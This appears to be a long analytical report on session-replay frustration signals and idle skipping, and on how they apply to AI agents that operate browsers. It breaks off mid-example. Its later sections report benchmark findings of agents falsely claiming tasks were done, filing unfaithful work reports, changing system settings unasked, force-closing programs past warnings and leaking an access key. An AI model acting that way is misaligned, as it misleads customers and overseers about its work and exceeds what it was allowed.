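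During these pauses, the median distance between the cursor and where people were looking was 233 pixels, compared with 74 pixels at the moment of a click. The cursor also tended to reach a place about 0.7 seconds after the eye did. A replay that shows only the cursor can therefore mislead viewers about what the visitor was reading, especially during a pause.

The 58.8% is not an estimate of how much useful time a player would skip, because the researchers counted pauses of one second, while Fullstory waits four seconds and rrweb ten. They also looked only at the cursor, so someone who typed or scrolled with the mouse wheel could count as inactive. The participants were in a laboratory with a task to finish, whereas a visitor at home can leave the room. A laboratory study of this kind therefore can't show how much of the 93% inactive time in Fullstory's benchmark was spent reading and how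 much was spent away from the screen.

Cursor use also varied widely between people doing the same tasks. One participant left the cursor still 29% of the time and another 79%. If both visited the same shop and read the same pages with equal care, a player with a fixed threshold would probably still skip much more of the second person's visit. How closely the cursor followed the eye varied more between people than between tasks, so choosing a threshold for each page wouldn't fully solve the problem.

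#### Success without a click

People can also finish what they came to do without clicking. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Google researchers Li, Huffman and Tokuda examined Google searches after which the user neither clicked a result nor searched again within 24 hours. Search companies had usually treated such searches as failures. The researchers read samples from the United States, Japan and China and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each search directly. A search for the weather in New York qualified, but a search for free ringtones didn't, because the user would need to download something.

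| Country | Computer searches that a results page could answer | Phone searches that a results page could answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.8% | 54.8% |
| China | 23.3% | 49.8% |
| Japan | 19.0% | 32.3% |

These are upper limits. They include searches the researchers weren't sure about, and the researchers couldn't ask people what they wanted. When they checked Google's results pages, they judged that these clearly or possibly answered 56% of the searches on computers and 70% on phones. Averaged over the three countries, that is roughly a seventh of all abandoned computer searches and a third of all abandoned phone searches. Google benefits if people accept that a search without a click can succeed, but the examples are convincing.

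A results page is unusually good at giving quick answers, and a purchase requires clicks, so these percentages don't apply directly to a shop's website. But people also visit shops' websites to check opening hours, delivery charges or the size of a sofa, and for these visits Contentsquare's signal for page views without clicks would usually be wrong.

Hesitation is ambiguous too. In the 2011 Bing data, Huang and colleagues studied hovers in which the cursor rested on a result and moved away without a click. Searchers eventually clicked a result 7.0% of the time with no such hover, 16.7% after one and 25.2% after five. Repeated hovering went with growing interest in these searches, whereas Contentsquare treats five or more hovers over one element as a sign of frustration.

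The meaning of a hover also depended on the result's position. A later click was less likely after someone hovered over the first result and moved away. For lower results it was more likely, presumably because few people looked that far down unless something caught their attention. A single rule for all hovers would miss this difference, and there is no obvious reason to expect a single rule to work better for pauses.

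#### How practitioners treat pauses

CXL's *Analyze session recordings*, a checklist for people who work on websites, includes "long pauses or delays where the user may be lost" among the things to look for. In the Yahoo data, people who found the answer without clicking stayed on the results page for a median of 13.1 seconds, compared with 8.2 seconds for those who didn't. The times varied so widely that Brückner and colleagues call them approximately the same. Either way, they don't support the idea that a long stay means the user is lost.

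*Session Recordings*, a guide to using replays to increase sales, recommends skipping pauses in any recording longer than two minutes, because a visitor who does nothing for 15 minutes has probably changed tabs or gone for coffee. Once viewers find a part they want to study, it recommends turning skipping off and watching that part again at normal speed. This advice is sensible for faults that show up in clicks and typing, but it works less well for hesitation, which the guide also recommends looking for. Skipping hides hesitation during the first viewing, so viewers may never go back to watch it.

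If the player still shows how long each pause lasted, the viewer can use what the visitor did before and after a pause to help interpret it. A visitor who opens a page of delivery terms and pauses for 20 seconds is probably reading. If the same pause follows a "Card declined" message and the visitor then opens the help page, they are more likely to be having trouble. The viewer could still be wrong, but would have better evidence than the pause alone.

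### Problems that leave no signal

Some of the most expensive problems on a website occur in visits that look successful. Suppose a company advertises accounting software at €12 a month, with a small note that the price is per employee. A customer with eight employees expects to pay €12, clicks "Buy" once and sees the order confirmation, but the first bill is €96. The session contains no rage clicks, dead clicks or errors, because the website worked as its programmers intended.

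Entering a wrong value can also produce none of these signals. If a customer types 21 instead of 12 for the house number, the form accepts it and the parcel goes to a stranger. A traveller who books a hotel for 6 July instead of 7 June may not notice until they arrive. Form checks catch impossible values, such as 31 June, but not possible values that the customer didn't mean.

Filtering by outcome would find a visitor who gave up after one click on a broken "Pay" button, but it misses a mistaken order that went through. AI agents can make this kind of mistake too. The evidence usually appears after the session, in a cancellation, a returned parcel or an angry phone call.

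Replay can be very useful once complaints show which sessions to watch. If ten customers complain about the same bill, support staff can open their sessions and may find that none of them scrolled down to the note about employees, which would help explain the complaints.

But relying on complaints also leaves out users who have problems and don't complain, which is one of Fullstory's best arguments for automatic signals. In its guide, Fullstory assumes that most customers don't report a bad experience to the company, and cites a survey in which only 43% of consumers said they would leave feedback about a problem. The true share is probably lower, because people who answer surveys are likely to be more willing than average to give feedback, a kind of bias Fullstory warns about in the same guide.

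In the same survey, 64% of consumers said they were likely to leave a site without completing a purchase if they met a problem. This is weak evidence of how many really leave, because it records what people expect to do and was collected by a company that sells software for finding such problems. If the figure is even roughly right, the signals could miss many of these consumers, because the signals often miss people who give up quickly. Fullstory's form abandonment signal would catch those who had begun to fill in a form, but not those who misread a price and left without touching anything.

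Watching the whole session may not solve the problem either. *Session Recordings* describes visitors who return to a pricing page two or three times, perhaps because they can't tell the Pro plan from the Premium plan. They might also be comparing the price with a competitor's or waiting for a manager's approval. The guide recommends recruiting ten suitable testers, giving them a situation that clearly calls for the Premium plan, and listening to what they say as they choose. This test provides much better evidence of a misunderstanding than any number of replays, because the testers explain their reasoning and the researcher already knows the right answer.

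### The case for imperfect signals

Vendors can reply, as Fullstory does, that their signals only need to help staff choose what to watch. Fullstory admits that all its frustration signals can produce false positives, and says staff must watch a session to find out whether a thrashed cursor meant frustration or a broken mouse. Its guide also gives innocent reasons for dead clicks, such as clicking the background of a page to close a pop-up window.

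A rough calculation suggests that flags can help viewers find frustrated visitors even when most of the flags are wrong. *Session Recordings* gives the example of a site with 1,000 sessions a day that last 90 seconds each, or 25 hours of recordings. A viewer with one hour can watch 40 sessions. If 5% of visitors are frustrated, 40 random sessions will include about two of them. If the viewer instead picks 40 sessions flagged by a model as accurate as the one in the mock shop, about eight will come from frustrated visitors, four times as many, and the other 32 flags will be wrong.

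The calculation uses laboratory accuracy, and a commercial rule could be more or less accurate. But it shows why a signal too weak to label an individual visitor can still be good enough to sort a list.

The argument is weaker for problems that produce no signal. Staff who watch only flagged sessions will never see the customer who misunderstood the €12 price. They may also stop looking for such problems if the flagged sessions keep them busy.

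#### Comparing thousands of sessions

Site owners can use signals more reliably to compare groups than to judge individuals. If the share of sessions with rage clicks on the payment page doubles the day after an update, something has probably changed, even if half of the rage clicks are false positives. Hibbeln and colleagues propose a similar use of cursor data, in which a company shows two versions of a page to random groups of visitors and checks whether one produces slower movement and longer paths.

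This only works if the false positives stay about the same. A new picture gallery would add harmless rapid clicks, and a button farther down the page would lengthen cursor paths without upsetting anyone. Hibbeln and colleagues specify pages with a similar structure, which reduces the second problem but also limits the method to fairly small changes.

Counts from many sessions can also correct a misleading impression from watching recordings. *Session Recordings* describes a hypothetical viewer who watches 100 visits, sees only five people use a new section of the home page, and decides to remove it. But all five later bought something, while only one of the other 95 did. The section may have helped them, or they may have used it because they already wanted to buy. With a count of purchases across thousands of sessions, the viewer would see a reason to keep the section, and an experiment with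 two versions of the page could show whether it increases purchases.

#### How to measure what the signals miss

A direct test would compare the problems that people find with and without signals. Researchers could ask one group of viewers to watch 200 random sessions in full, with no marks or scores, and a second group to watch only the 20 of those sessions that the product ranked highest. Comparing the groups' lists of problems and viewing times would show which problems the ranking missed and how much time it saved. A usability test of the same tasks, with a researcher present to ask questions, could reveal misunderstandings that neither group could see.

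None of the cursor and search studies described above made this comparison. The customer stories can't replace it, because each begins with a problem someone found.

A company can run a cheap version of the test by watching some sessions at random. If a problem affects a share *p* of sessions, the number a viewer must watch for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1 - p)}$$

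For a problem in 5% of sessions, *n* is 59, which takes about an hour and a half to watch at 90 seconds per session. For a problem in 1% of sessions, *n* is 299, which takes about seven and a half hours. Watching random sessions is therefore a practical way to check whether the signals miss a common problem, provided the viewer would recognise it on the screen. It soon becomes impractical for rare problems, which are where a filter saves the most time if the problem produces a signal.

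## Which of these rules work when an AI agent operates the browser?

Rules that depend on how the page responds to a click, such as those for dead clicks and error clicks, mostly still work when an AI agent operates the browser. Those for rage clicks, thrashed cursors and other signals based on human speed or hand movement mostly don't. An agent carries out a task by clicking, typing and scrolling, and it waits between actions while its model computes the next one. These waits are usually too long for repeated clicks to count as rage clicks, and many are long enough for the replay player to skip.

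### Two people who might watch

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a kettle, and the agent leaves the shop's site without paying. The shop's staff may replay the visit to find out why, and the customer may want to check what the agent did.

The shop's recorder logs only what happens on the shop's own pages, so the replay won't show the agent comparing prices on other sites or looking up the delivery address in the customer's email. Agents increasingly do this kind of work. Most tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, involve at least two applications or services. Tasks in the benchmark take more than 250 agent steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version.

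The customer needs a record from the agent's side, which the software that runs the agent can make by saving each action with the screenshots the model received. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) does this in its tests of how fast agents work. This record can cover every site and program the agent used, but it usually lacks the page's internal structure and JavaScript errors, so most of the replay products' rules can't run on it unchanged.

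The agent's own record makes a replay easier to condense because the software can log exactly when the model was computing. A player could cut those waits without an idle threshold, while the shop's player can only estimate idle time from gaps between user actions.

### How an agent's actions reach the page

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports that most browsing agents act through an automation framework such as Playwright or through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which lets other software control the browser. A click sent this way normally produces the same events in the page as a click with a physical mouse, so the recorder logs it as a user action. The same is true of agents that control the mouse and keyboard of a whole desktop.

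An agent can also run a script inside the page that triggers a button's click event or writes a value directly into a form field. The page receives the click without the mouse movement, press and release that normally come before it. rrweb 0.7.10, which doesn't distinguish scripts from people, still counts this as a user action. But some buttons respond to the press rather than the click, so a scripted click on them does nothing, and a replay product could report a dead click on a button that works for people.

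Some agents can bypass the page by sending a request to the shop's server, either directly or through a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The recorder is a script on the page, so it never starts if the page doesn't load. Adobe's *Analyze traffic from conversational AI tools* describes the same limit in Adobe's analytics, which register a visit only if JavaScript runs on the page.

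| How the agent acts | What the site's recorder logs |
|---|---|
| Automation framework or DevTools Protocol | Clicks, text input and scrolling, often with little mouse movement |
| Mouse and keyboard of the whole desktop | The same kinds of event as for a person |
| Script inside the page | A click or a changed form value, often without mouse movement or key presses |
| Network request sent from an open page | Only the page changes that follow, if any |
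| Direct request to the server, or a shell command | Nothing |

One agent can use several of these routes in the same visit. It might open the kettle's page, read the price and place the order with a direct request. The shop's replay would show a visitor who left without buying, although the order went through. The agent's own record could contain every step if the software logs requests and commands as well as clicks.

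### What happens to the cursor

Wang and colleagues built a website that logged visitors' input and had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and take part in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 visits. With some agents, the cursor jumped to whatever they clicked instead of moving there continuously. Some pasted text instead of typing it, and some filled in forms through change events, which report a field's new value but not key presses.

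Akamai, which sells web security and delivery services, found similarly sparse paths in its own data. The cursor appears at one point, moves directly to another and clicks. In a companion article, Akamai says that agents' mouse sequences don't wander or backtrack.

A thrashed cursor rule therefore has almost nothing to detect. In the simple version described earlier, a straight path has a ratio of 1, the lowest possible, even when the task is going badly. Contentsquare's signal for repeated hovering would probably detect just as little.

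The cursor's position between clicks is also a weak clue to a person's attention, and it reveals very little about an agent's, because the agent's model receives a whole screenshot or the page's structure at once. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Agent Are You?* that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can select a button lower down, while one that reads the page's structure may find the button without scrolling. In a replay of the second kind of agent, the page may jump to a button with no visible sign of a search.

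### Where an agent's time goes

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from the first OSWorld, which covers office programs, the Chrome browser and other desktop software. Both agents used a large model to plan each step. Agent S2 then used a model to reflect on the result, while GTA1 generated several candidate actions and used a second model call to choose among them.

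| Share of task time | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflecting on the result | 33.6% | Not used |
| Judging candidate actions | Not used | 22.5% |
| Carrying out actions | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Taking screenshots | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The agents spent the remaining time looking up earlier experience and finding the right screen coordinates. Clicking and typing took less than 2% of the time, so a replay of these agents would be almost entirely gaps. On one task, Agent S2 took more than 40 minutes to complete 50 steps, an average of more than 48 seconds a step.

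Newer agents are much faster than those. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues published timings for 56 combinations of model, settings and controlling software on 50 tasks from the first OSWorld, and for 21 combinations on 52 tasks from the second. They counted "batches" because a model can request several actions in one response. Clicking a field, typing a word and pressing Enter can be one batch of three actions.

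Dividing the average task time by the average number of batches gives a rough estimate of the gap between bursts of activity. The last column shows the result of applying rrweb's fast-forward rule to a gap of that length.

| Model and reasoning setting | Tasks | Time per task | Batches per task | Seconds per batch | Speed in rrweb 0.7.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | OSWorld | 86 s | 14.0 | 6.1 | Normal |
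| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | OSWorld | 127 s | 16.6 | 7.7 | Normal |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | OSWorld | 90 s | 5.9 | 15.3 | 3 times |
| Kimi K3, maximum | OSWorld | 444 s | 11.7 | 37.9 | 8 times |
| Claude Opus 5, low | OSWorld 2.0 | 1,386 s | 146.5 | 9.5 | Normal |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | OSWorld 2.0 | 914 s | 51.3 | 17.8 | 4 times |
| Kimi K3, maximum | OSWorld 2.0 | 4,825 s | 66.4 | 72.7 | 15 times |

The estimates include the few seconds needed to carry out the actions and capture the screen, and individual gaps vary around the average. Aggarwal and colleagues measured the agent's time separately from this action and capture time over five runs of GPT-6 Astra at its low setting. The agent, mainly the model, took 75.7 of the 89.5 seconds per task, or 85%.

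Desktop tasks may also differ from visits to an online shop. Akamai often found gaps of two to three seconds between mouse events in agents' web sessions. Wang and colleagues' seven agents usually finished their web tasks within three minutes, although Skyvern needed up to ten minutes to book a flight.

These timings fit badly with some vendors' descriptions of agents. Quantum Metric, a session replay company, claims on its *AI Agent Visibility* product page that AI visitors don't hesitate and "act instantly". An agent can carry out a batch of actions very quickly, but most agents then wait longer than a person who knows what to click next.

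### Idle rules and model waits

Choosing a four-second or ten-second threshold made little difference in the five-minute human visit described earlier, but it can greatly change the replay of an agent's session. Claude Opus 5's average gap of 6.1 seconds counts as inactive, at least in part, under Fullstory's four-second rule, but rrweb, with its ten-second threshold, would play it at normal speed. GPT-6 Astra's average gap of 15.3 seconds exceeds both thresholds. The two models took about the same time per OSWorld task, yet an rrweb replay would last roughly 30 seconds for Astra and nearly a minute and a half for Opus.

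An agent's waits can cross the skipping threshold partway through a visit. Abhyankar and colleagues found that later steps could take about three times as long as early ones because the agent sent the model a growing history of its actions. If an agent's waits grew from six seconds to 18, an rrweb replay would play the first part of the visit at normal speed and skip the waits in the last part. Newer systems can reuse some of the earlier computation, so their waits should grow less.

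Skipping the time an agent spends waiting for its model loses less information about the page than skipping a person's pauses. A person's long pause may mean that the page is confusing, but the length of an agent's pause depends heavily on its model and settings. Contentsquare's signal for more than ten seconds without clicks or hovers would count against nearly every page a slow agent visits, however clear the page is.

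The page usually responds to an agent's action during the wait before the next one, and the viewer needs to see that response. The viewer also needs to know when the agent took its last screenshot. In Aggarwal and colleagues' standard set-up, the software waits two seconds after a batch of actions, then takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. That screenshot doesn't show anything that changes while the model computes.

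Suppose an agent clicked "Pay" at 2.6 seconds in the invented checkout visit and took its next action 15.3 seconds later, at 17.9 seconds. Its screenshot at about 5 seconds would show "Processing", and "Card declined" would appear at 9.4 seconds. Someone watching the shop's replay would see that message stay on the screen for more than eight seconds and could easily conclude that the agent had ignored it, when the model was still working from the "Processing" screenshot. The shop can't check this because screenshots leave no entry in the site's log, but the customer could check it in the agent's own record.

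Agents sometimes take another screenshot without doing anything else. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the built-in delay, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window and received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared. It requested another 5.8 seconds later. In a recording of a web page, the model's waits before and after that request would look like a single long pause. Removing the delay also increased the average task time from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds.

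rrweb skips inactivity too slowly for long tasks. It takes about five seconds to skip each gap, so a task with 250 steps would take about 21 minutes to watch even if the player skipped every wait. Someone reviewing an agent's work would do better with a player that shows the next screenshot at each key press.

### Ten clicks on a broken button

Suppose an agent clicks an unresponsive "Pay" button ten times, once every eight seconds. Each time, the model receives a screenshot of the unchanged page and the agent clicks again. A person who clicked the button ten times would probably trigger several kinds of frustration signals, but the agent triggers only one.

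The nine gaps between the clicks last eight seconds each. Under Fullstory's rule, the session becomes inactive four seconds after each click, so half of every gap counts as inactive. rrweb skips none of the gaps because its default threshold is ten seconds.

No published time limit for rage clicks is long enough to catch the agent's repeated clicks. Datadog's one-second window and Sentry's seven-second window each contain only one of them, and Sentry requires three. Hotjar, highlight.io and PostHog have shorter limits than Sentry. The dead click rule works much better. Sentry can record a dead click every time, because seven seconds pass without a response before each new click.

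If the model takes 12 seconds instead of eight, the frustration signals stay the same but the playback changes.

| | A click every 8 seconds | A click every 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first click to last | 72 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Inactive under Fullstory's rule, without the first 4 seconds of each gap | 36 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Gaps that rrweb 0.7.10 skips | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9, at twice normal speed |
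| Viewing time in rrweb 0.7.10 | 72 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Rage clicks in Datadog or Sentry | None | None |
| Dead clicks in Sentry | 10 | 10 |

The slower agent's replay is shorter because only its gaps are long enough to skip. In a player that skips idle time completely, the ten clicks would play back to back and look like rage clicking, even though the session contains no rage clicks.

The session may still go unnoticed despite its ten dead clicks. Under the combined rule that PPC Land attributes to Fullstory, the session wouldn't count as frustrated, because it has only one type of signal. Mouseflow gives no points for dead clicks on real buttons. Contentsquare's signal for three or more clicks on the same button would detect the repetition if the signal has no time limit, as its published description suggests.

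A very fast agent can still trigger Sentry's rule. If it clicks every two to three seconds, the lower end of Akamai's range, it can make three clicks in seven seconds. It would not trigger Datadog's rule, which requires about four clicks in one second.

#### A test for repetition without a time limit

Real agents get stuck like this. Abhyankar and colleagues describe GTA1's attempt to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. The planning model correctly chose to click the list of search engines, but a second model, which turns plans into screen coordinates, kept selecting points near the browser's tabs. The agent repeated the mistake for 18 steps over 27 minutes, about 90 seconds a step. The browser's settings and tabs aren't part of any website, so no website's recorder could have logged those clicks, and only a record from the agent's side would show them.

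To find such loops, the researchers compared each step with the next. They looked for similar planner text, similar action text, clicks within 50 pixels of each other, and nearly identical screenshots. Any two of these four signs were enough to identify a loop. The test ignores the time between steps, so it works as well at 90 seconds as at eight. In tasks that failed after more than 50 steps, it classified 66% of the steps as wasted.

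A replay vendor could build a similar rule from data it already has, by counting clicks in the same place that leave the page unchanged, however much time passes between them. It would catch the agent at the "Pay" button at either speed, and the patient human customers whom speed-based rules miss. Its false alarm rate is unknown, because Abhyankar and colleagues applied their test only to long failures. A clock on the page would also stop it from working, as it does with dead click rules, unless the software ignored small changes.

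A rule that counts only clicks would miss repeated key presses at any speed. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview, at its lowest reasoning setting, repeatedly tried to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. It generated less text at that setting than at the medium one, but its tasks took longer, averaging 492 seconds compared with 268.

#### When an agent's rage clicks are false

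Batches create the opposite problem. Suppose a customer wants six kettles, and the agent requests five clicks on the working "+" button in one response. One standard system in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests needs about 0.15 seconds per click. If it ran the five clicks back to back, they would take well under a second and count as a rage click under both Datadog's and highlight.io's rules. The fastest system they tested needs less than 0.03 seconds per click, which would meet even Hotjar's half-second limit.

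An agent sends several clicks together only when the model predicts that they will all work. If it clicks a broken button repeatedly, it usually checks the screen after each attempt, so the clicks come seconds apart. A rage click in an agent's session is therefore more likely to mean that the agent was increasing the quantity of an item than that it was stuck.

Noibu, which sells software for monitoring online shops, suggests treating fewer rage clicks and fewer pauses while scrolling as signs of an agent. This advice fits the timings above, though Noibu adds that no single signal is conclusive. But a lack of rage clicks isn't evidence that agents find the site easy to use.

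### Dead clicks, error clicks and quick returns

Dead clicks are the most useful frustration signal for agents, but an agent can also cause one by missing its target on a working page. GTA1, for example, planned correctly but chose the wrong coordinates in 23% of its failures. If an agent aims at "Pay" and hits the empty space beside it, Fullstory records a dead click, but Sentry doesn't because it ignores clicks on empty space. Before changing the page, a shop should check whether people also produce dead clicks there.

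An agent's software can also hide dead clicks. HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, reports that many agents add their own elements to the pages they visit. Genspark, for example, inserts a floating bar into every page. If an agent's software redraws such an element after each click, a rule that counts any page change as a response would treat clicks on a broken button as successful.

The error-click rule needs little adjustment for agents. If a click runs faulty code, the error occurs whether a person or an agent clicked, and Datadog's limit of 100 milliseconds after the action doesn't depend on how long the model takes afterwards. An agent's slowness may help, because it is easier to tell which click caused an error when clicks are several seconds apart. The signal fails when the agent bypasses the button with a direct request, and it can mislead if the agent's own script causes the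 error.

Whether Hotjar's U-turn rule works for an agent depends on the model's speed. Hotjar counts a U-turn if the visitor goes back within seven seconds, but an agent that opens the wrong page normally has to wait for a screenshot and a model response before it can leave. At 6.1 seconds per batch it might just qualify, but at 15.3 seconds it almost never would, so the same wrong turn could appear as a U-turn for one agent and an ordinary page view for another.

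### Long waits and split sessions

Waiting for the model will seldom be enough to split a session. Even Kimi K3's average of 73 seconds per batch on OSWorld 2.0 is far below Fullstory's 30-minute limit. A session is more likely to split because the agent is working elsewhere. Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting took 51 minutes on average for an OSWorld 2.0 task, so it could be away from any one site for a long time.

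An agent might put a kettle in the basket, spend 35 minutes comparing prices on other sites and then come back to pay. Fullstory would count two sessions, and the first would look like an abandoned basket. The same thing would happen if the agent waited that long for the customer to approve the purchase. The agent's own record need not be split there, because it can cover the whole task from the customer's instruction to the end.

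### How vendors identify agents

A site owner who wants different rules for agents must first identify which visits came from agents. Research suggests that the events in a replay log are good evidence of this. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on features of visitors' browsers and behaviour, and it detected all seven of their agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one. Kang and colleagues combined behaviour with network data and correctly identified every agent, crawler and person in their test.

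Both results come from test websites and from agents the researchers had already selected, so accuracy on a busy shop's site would probably be lower. Agents could also start to imitate human input. Akamai found that its model mistook some people for agents, typically those who opened a page, clicked one link and left.

Microsoft Clarity has several features for automated traffic. Its AI Bot Activity dashboard identifies verified bots from the server logs of content delivery networks, which pass web pages on to visitors. It can therefore count bots that never run Clarity's recording script, but their visits leave nothing to replay. *New in Clarity* introduces a separate card that estimates what share of recorded sessions are likely bots and lets customers exclude them. The newest feature, added in August 2026, compares how much AI systems read a site with how many visitors they send to it.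 *Understand Which AI Crawlers Drive Real Visits with AI Scrape-to-Referral Insights* describes links from this feature to session recordings, but those recordings show the visitors who arrive from AI assistants.

Excluding bots makes sense for a shop that wants to study people, but it is a mistake if the excluded visits include agents that failed to buy something for a real customer.

Quantum Metric goes further than Clarity here. It gives every session an Agent Probability Score and sorts sessions into human, uncertain and agent. The company says its product shows where likely agents stall, repeat actions, hit errors or give up, and points to causes such as a button with no machine-readable label. Reporting repeated actions is the right idea for the agent at the "Pay" button. But Quantum Metric doesn't publish its detection rule or any accuracy figures, so customers can't tell whether it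 would catch ten clicks at eight-second intervals.

At Datadog, a proposed change to the recorder's code would label agent sessions. nguyexua (2026), in *Add AI agent detection for RUM sessions*, submitted it as a draft in May, behind an experimental setting. The code first looks for direct evidence, such as a browser flag that automation software sets, and for technical signs such as a browser without a visible window. It then analyses the replay log. After ten interactions, it checks for typing or scrolling without any mouse or touch movement, for very few mouse movements per click, and for suspiciously regular timing. It measures regularity with the coefficient of variation:

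$$CV = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{average gap}}$$

Ten clicks exactly eight seconds apart have a coefficient of 0, so the agent at the "Pay" button would be easy to detect. An agent that works in batches would be harder to detect by timing. If it repeatedly performs three actions 0.15 seconds apart and then waits 15 seconds, the coefficient is about 1.4, which is far from regular. The test of mouse movement would have to detect that agent instead. The draft adds a label to the session and describes no change to Datadog's rules for rage clicks or dead clicks.

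Fullstory's advice on spotting AI traffic recommends bot management services, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop software) and monitoring for unusually frequent requests to a site's servers. Monitoring request frequency may find fast automated programs, but an agent that clicks "Pay" every eight seconds makes fewer requests than many people do. LogRocket promotes AI that reviews sessions but doesn't appear to publish a method for identifying agents among visitors.

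None of these companies has announced different idle thresholds or rage click limits for agent sessions. Clarity and the Datadog draft both distinguish agents from people, which would let a site owner apply different rules to each group.

A single label for each session, however accurate, would not work for visits that a person and an agent share. Snowplow's *Agentic Browsing Breaks Sessions* describes a visitor who arrives on a site, asks an agent in the browser to book a flight and returns when it has finished. A ten-second gap before the handover may be the person reading the fare conditions, while the same gap afterward may be the agent waiting for its model to respond. To treat both correctly, the software would have to detect the handover and change its rules mid-session.

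## Where do an agent's consequential mistakes fall, and what marks would find them?

An agent can make a serious mistake while every click works. It may book the wrong night, edit the wrong record or report a refund it never requested, and the website's log will look the same as for a successful visit. Marks for errors, dead clicks and loops help find other mistakes, which are also common. To help viewers find the mistakes that look normal in the log, a player would have to mark consequential steps, such as payments and deletions, and let viewers compare them with the customer's instruction and the model's reasoning.

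### Which mistakes leave a trace?

| Mistake | Example | What the website's log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Missed target | The agent clicks beside the "Pay" button | A click without a response |
| Loop | It keeps opening the same wrong page and going back | Repeated clicks and page views |
| Technical failure | The server rejects a form | Often an error |
| Wrong value | It books a room for the wrong night | An ordinary form entry and submission |
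| Wrong record | It changes the address of another customer with the same name | An ordinary edit |
| Unrequested action | It adds a warranty to an order | An ordinary click |
| Omission | It never sends the email | Nothing |
| False report | It tells the customer that a refund is on its way | Nothing, because the report goes to the customer |

*OSWorld 2.0* reports how often several of these occur. Four models each attempted all 108 tasks. GPT-5.5 then labelled a structured report of every run, including its own, and people checked the labels. A run could get several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

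| Label | MiniMax M3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result wrong in some respect | 95.4% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Stopped early or wrongly declared the task done | 75.0% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Loops or repeated attempts to recover | 95.4% | 81.5% | 56.5% | 90.7% |
| Lost track of the plan or goal | 81.5% | 41.7% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| Misread the screen or missed a target | 61.1% | 52.8% | 20.4% | 46.3% |
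| Ran out of steps or time | 31.5% | 12.0% | 0.9% | 24.1% |

Loops and wrong results often occurred together. Opus 4.7 had loops in 98 of its 108 runs and a wrong final result in 91, so at least 81 runs had both. A mark on the loop would lead the viewer to the right session, but not necessarily to the mistake that caused the wrong result. Loops are also a poor guide to which sessions failed. Only ten runs had no loop, so at least five of the 15 successful runs had one.

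GPT-5.5's failures were less visible. It reached a wrong final result in 92 runs and looped in 61, so at least 31 runs ended with a wrong result but no loop. In 77 runs it worked mainly through code, files or direct requests to other software, much of which a website's recorder would miss.

The four models completed only 4.6% to 14% of these very hard tasks. Newer models may fail less often, or in different ways.

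#### Finishing without succeeding

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) separates finishing a task from getting it right. Further training by trial and reward raised the share of web research questions that one agent completed from 50.7% to 88.7%, but the share it answered correctly rose only from 22.0% to 31.3%.

If every correct answer came from a completed run, unfinished runs made up 63% of the failures before this training and 16% after it. Marking sessions that end abruptly would then have caught most of the failures before training but few of those after it, so this kind of mark may become less useful as agents improve.

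*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the records it was meant to change show that it did not. One of its tests used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where changes can be checked in a database. Among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished, false success accounted for 75.8% of failures, with rates ranging from 13% to 89% between models. Agents often looked up information, changed nothing and then claimed to be done. False success was more common on easier tasks, which customers are probably least likely to check.

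Coding agents also overstate their success. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3%) were of this kind. One agent had to replace a text field with a drop-down list. It changed one form, checked that the software still built, and reported that all changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still had text fields. A viewer who looked only for a failed build would have missed the mistake.

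Agents have similar trouble with changes to calendars, notes, reminders and email. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark that includes such tools, found missing, incomplete or misdirected changes in 95.4% of failed runs. This category combines mistakes that need different marks. A player could mark an email sent to the wrong person, but if the agent never sent the email, there is no sent message to mark.

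#### Unrequested actions and empty pages

In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs. Opus 4.7 changed system settings in 35 runs and GPT-5.5 in six. Some agents force-closed programs that had displayed a warning. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site as instructed, but one of the files contained a secret access key. The upload worked, so an error mark would not have revealed the leak.

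A web server can also report success without delivering anything useful. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) examined pages that arrived with status 200, the code for a successful request. Automatic labeling classed 20.9% of them as lacking their main content. Some were block pages or error messages, and others were empty shells that a script was supposed to fill. Zhang used a simple program that doesn't run such scripts, so the share should be lower for an agent with a full browser. But an agent that reads pages with such a program could base its next decision on a nearly empty page, and a timeline that marks failed requests would not mark that request.

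### A booking in which every click works

Suppose a customer in Britain asks an agent to book a hotel in Leeds for the night before a meeting. The invitation gives the date as 05/11, meaning 5 November. The model reads it in the American order, as 11 May. The agent waits 16 seconds between bursts of activity, close to the average for one of the agents timed in the previous section.

| Time | What the agent does | What the page does |
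|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Opens the invitation in the customer's webmail | Displays "05/11, Leeds" |
| 0–16 s | The model decides that it needs the night of 10 May | Nothing |
| 16 s | Opens a hotel's website | Loads a search form |
| 32 s | Enters 10 May and one night, and clicks "Search" | Lists the available rooms |
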